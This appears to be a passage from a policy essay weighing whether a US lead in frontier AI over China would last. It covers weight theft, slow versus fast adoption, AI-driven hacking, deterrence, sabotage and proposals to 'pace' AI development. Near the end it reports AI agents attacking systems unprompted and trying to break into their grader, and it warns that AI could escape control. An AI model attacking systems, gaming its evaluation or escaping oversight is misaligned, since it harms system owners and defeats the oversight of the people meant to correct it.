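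Espionage is harder to stop than distillation, which a lab can limit by closing accounts. Schneider and Mittelsteadt quote Amodei's 2023 answer on whether his company could protect its weights if stealing them were a state's top priority: "No. They would succeed." Security may have improved since. But in October 2026 Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND study, still thought the leading labs were not on course to withstand a state. Parrack called the American lead "functionally illusory" if China could close most of it overnight through theft or distillation. Parrack thinks the labs would probably need outside help to secure themselves, and that developing AI more slowly would give them time to do it.

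## Whether better models bring lasting power

Better models strengthen a country only when people there use them in factories, offices, laboratories and armed forces. A rival whose models are a year behind loses little if widespread use takes decades, but if it takes weeks, even a short lead might give the leading country time to do something the rival cannot undo.

### Why the gains may come slowly

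Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades. They give their reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay that gave their newsletter its name, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. It means that AI will change society through the same gradual process, which has four stages:

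1. **Invention.** Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
2. **Innovation.** Companies turn the methods into products.
3. **Adoption.** A person, team or firm decides to use a product.
4. **Diffusion.** Use spreads through society, and firms, laws and habits change to make the most of it.

Each stage can only go so fast. Where mistakes can do serious harm, developers have to test a product gradually in the real world. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Early tests can also mislead. The health software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Organisations also rely on unwritten knowledge, so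 each may have to work out for itself how to use AI.

Electricity shows how long this can take. According to the economic historian Paul David, it barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who switched to electric power saw large gains only after they had redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

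Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", so it would apply even if recursive self-improvement worked as Amodei expects. Suppose the US gets powerful AI in 2028 and takes ten years to spread it through its economy, while China gets equally good models in 2029 and takes eight years. China would finish in 2037, a year before the US.

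But they leave out military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. A decisive advantage would matter most there, so a reader could accept everything they say about the economy and still think a short lead might decide a war.

### Spreading a technology or inventing it

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about why some countries overtook others during past industrial revolutions. Ding thinks how widely a country adopts general-purpose technologies, those with uses in many sectors, matters more than whether it dominates the newest industries and keeps the profits, which is a common explanation. Wellisz (2024) explains Ding's view in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund.

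Japan is Ding's most recent case. In the 1980s it excelled at semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the US. It didn't, because American firms used computers across far more of the economy, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*. They could do so because the US had a broad supply of software engineers and computer scientists. Ding calls such a supply "skill infrastructure" and thinks it largely determines how fast a technology spreads.

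If Ding is right, being first to powerful AI would matter less than Amodei thinks, but the US might still hold a lasting economic advantage for reasons that have little to do with who has the best model. Ding judged in 2024 that the US was better placed than China to train the people who would spread AI. He also thinks China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts suggest, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*.

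Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2021), with electricity as their main case. They expect a general-purpose technology to affect armies broadly but late, and to favour those that can draw on a strong civilian industry. This partly covers what Narayanan and Kapoor leave out. But AI might spread faster than any technology Ding studied if it did much of the work of adoption, such as helping to redesign factories and retrain regiments, which electricity could not do.

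### The case for fast adoption

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the boldest determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to approve it. In another survey, 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. Because a language model works somewhat like a human assistant, people can fit it into their work without redesigning anything.

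The number of users may overstate the change. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure, since one short session could shape an important government decision. That is true, but a country doesn't become much stronger because its officials ask a chatbot for advice. The example of the electric factory suggests that large gains come from reorganising work.

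The AI Futures Project's forecast depends mainly on how fast AI labs, the government and the military adopt AI, so it doesn't require the whole economy to move fast. The labs have adopted AI quickly, as the speed-up at Anthropic shows. The project admits that industry has higher barriers, especially where AI needs robots and refitted factories, but expects AI to help overcome them.

Anthropic claims that a government could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years", and gives autonomous targeting, finding software flaws and coordinating swarms as examples. It notes that the Chinese military already buys commercial models and has used DeepSeek's to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Weeks seems plausible for new software on equipment that an army already has, but much less plausible for new equipment.

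Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that a higher benchmark score does not produce drones. Someone has to mine the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the finished weapons to where the fighting is. A country could have the best model while its rival has more robots and working systems. Amodei accepted much of this in January 2025, when he gave China's industrial base as one reason China might pull ahead if both it and the US had powerful AI. Anthropic also concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

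Fast adoption would also help the follower. Arbel and Tokson point out that Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. If each side takes a month to field a new model and the rival is a year behind, only the leader's forces have the capability for about a year, until the rival fields a similar model. The leader may have something better by then, but it has to keep staying ahead unless it uses one of those periods to gain a lasting advantage.

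Anthropic expects advanced models to shorten research and development in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI widens the lead in other technologies. Chips are the most important of these, because chip-making is hard to copy and better chips would renew the compute advantage on which the rest of Amodei's argument depends. But Anthropic does not show that any of this has happened, and chip-making also depends on factories and specialised machines that take years to build.

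### What happened with Claude Mythos Preview

Hacking is a good test of both sides of the argument, because it needs no new factories. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the model a breakthrough in the AI race with China (The Star, *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*, 2026). A Chinese cybersecurity analyst, quoted by Anthropic, wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "a fully automatic Gatling gun".

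Anthropic says the model can find software flaws and chain them together without human help. The Chinese model Kimi K3, released three months later, still did much worse than the best American models in the British and American governments' hacking tests.

Some defenders moved quickly. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser used the model to help fix more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. But in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that many schools, hospitals and power grids lack the capacity to defend themselves. They therefore call Project Glasswing "important but insufficient".

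Attackers can use a new model without waiting for an organisation to change its practices, so slow defenders are easy targets. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and say their argument about slow diffusion covers the economy, not misuse. They also note that automated tools have for years found flaws faster than any human, and that defenders ended up benefiting because they had the same tools and better access to their own systems.

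It is harder to see how the US could turn such a lead into lasting power. A way of breaking into a system stops working once the owner fixes the flaw. The fix lasts, but it doesn't help only the US, since a safer Firefox also protects Chinese users. Still, an intelligence agency could use a few months' lead to break into foreign networks and stay there after the flaws were fixed, and outsiders might never know. Anthropic worries that Beijing could have used such a model to get further into American infrastructure if a Chinese lab had built it first.

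### Nuclear weapons and sabotage

A rival with nuclear weapons can refuse to give in even if it is far behind in AI. To remove that protection, the leader would have to destroy or disable nearly all of the rival's weapons at once and be confident it had succeeded, because a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could do this to China, since many of its nuclear systems are not connected to networks and would be hard to disrupt with a cyberattack. Amodei is less sure that deterrence would hold. Public evidence can't settle this disagreement, because the weapons in question don't exist yet.

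Deterrence is a strong argument against a decisive strategic advantage but a weaker one against a durable advantage. China's missiles could stop the US from conquering it or dictating its policies, but they would not stop American companies from winning markets or American forces from having better drones and cyber defences for many years.

Arbel and Tokson argue that the only way to win a military AI race for good is to disable the loser permanently. The leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research and keep watch afterwards, or threaten it with annihilation. They call an unprovoked attack of this kind a moral abomination, and think politicians who talk about winning should say whether that is what they mean. They also doubt that economic dominance would last, because customers can easily switch between AI models and often choose on cost or convenience.

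A rival might sabotage the leading country's AI projects before it is clear how much power the lead would bring. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any country that bids for sole control of superintelligent AI should expect this from other countries. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. They think these threats already deter countries from making such a bid.

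Bauschard makes the same point about a large American lead, which "could look like a closing window" to China. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. According to the report, Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought those projects were close to human-level AI. Because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, a war there would threaten the American lead in compute.

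A rival that sabotages the leader risks retaliation, and damaging a data centre may delay the leader by only a few months. The rival also has to know when to act, which is hard if progress comes from better algorithms running on the same chips, since little of that is visible from outside. But poor information could also lead it to attack a project that posed no threat. An attack becomes more likely as the advantage that rivals fear grows, so talk of locking in a permanent lead could make the lead harder to keep.

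### Whether the winner would control its AI

Tegmark's main objection in *The AGI Entente Delusion* is that the first country to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything may not be able to control it. He thinks researchers are closer to building such AI than to knowing how to control it. If so, the contest is a "suicide race", because both sides lose when either one builds it. He would rather countries build AI tools they know how to control, which could still bring most of the medical and economic benefits.

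Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's assumption, when he writes about China, that AI systems will obey the governments that own them, since he warns in his writing on safety that the same systems could escape human control.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes an incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The incident did little damage, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet.

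He disagrees with Tegmark about whether careful work can solve the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he thinks people can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Nobody has shown that people can safely build AI much more capable than themselves. A lesser failure of control would matter too, because an army that can't trust its AI will either hesitate to use it or use it and have accidents.

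### Spending the lead on safety

In the September essay, Amodei responds to the risk by arguing that the US needs to "pace" AI, slowing down enough for companies to make each model safe without halting progress. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would try to coordinate with China. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

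According to Bauschard, the same essay says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Most estimates from 2026 put the American lead at three to eight months, less than the year or two Amodei would like. The 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes to secure by 2028 would be enough, but if the US used the whole lead for safety, it would have none left to turn into a durable advantage.

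Amodei replies that coordinated pacing would give developers the time they need "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If all American companies slow down together, none loses ground to another. Keeping the lead over China also requires either that China slow down or that the US hold it back, and Amodei wants both. His essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). There has been some cooperation since, and in November Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

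The November essay goes further and proposes a law to slow the use of AI to build better AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already observes a 14-day wait, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026). The law would slow the feedback loop that Amodei once hoped would make the American lead last.

It would not necessarily cancel the lead. In the earlier example, a leader with 3.5 times the compute took 12 months to make progress that took the follower about 22. If the leader had to wait 90 days twice and did no useful research during the waits, it would need 18 months and would gain about four months on the follower instead of ten. In practice it would lose less, because its staff and older models could keep working.

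Amodei also thinks the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as Amodei's answer to people who object that China will not wait. Mowshowitz agrees, and Parrack's figures on compute support this view. But the US would have much less room for caution if China stole the models while American companies were still making them safe.
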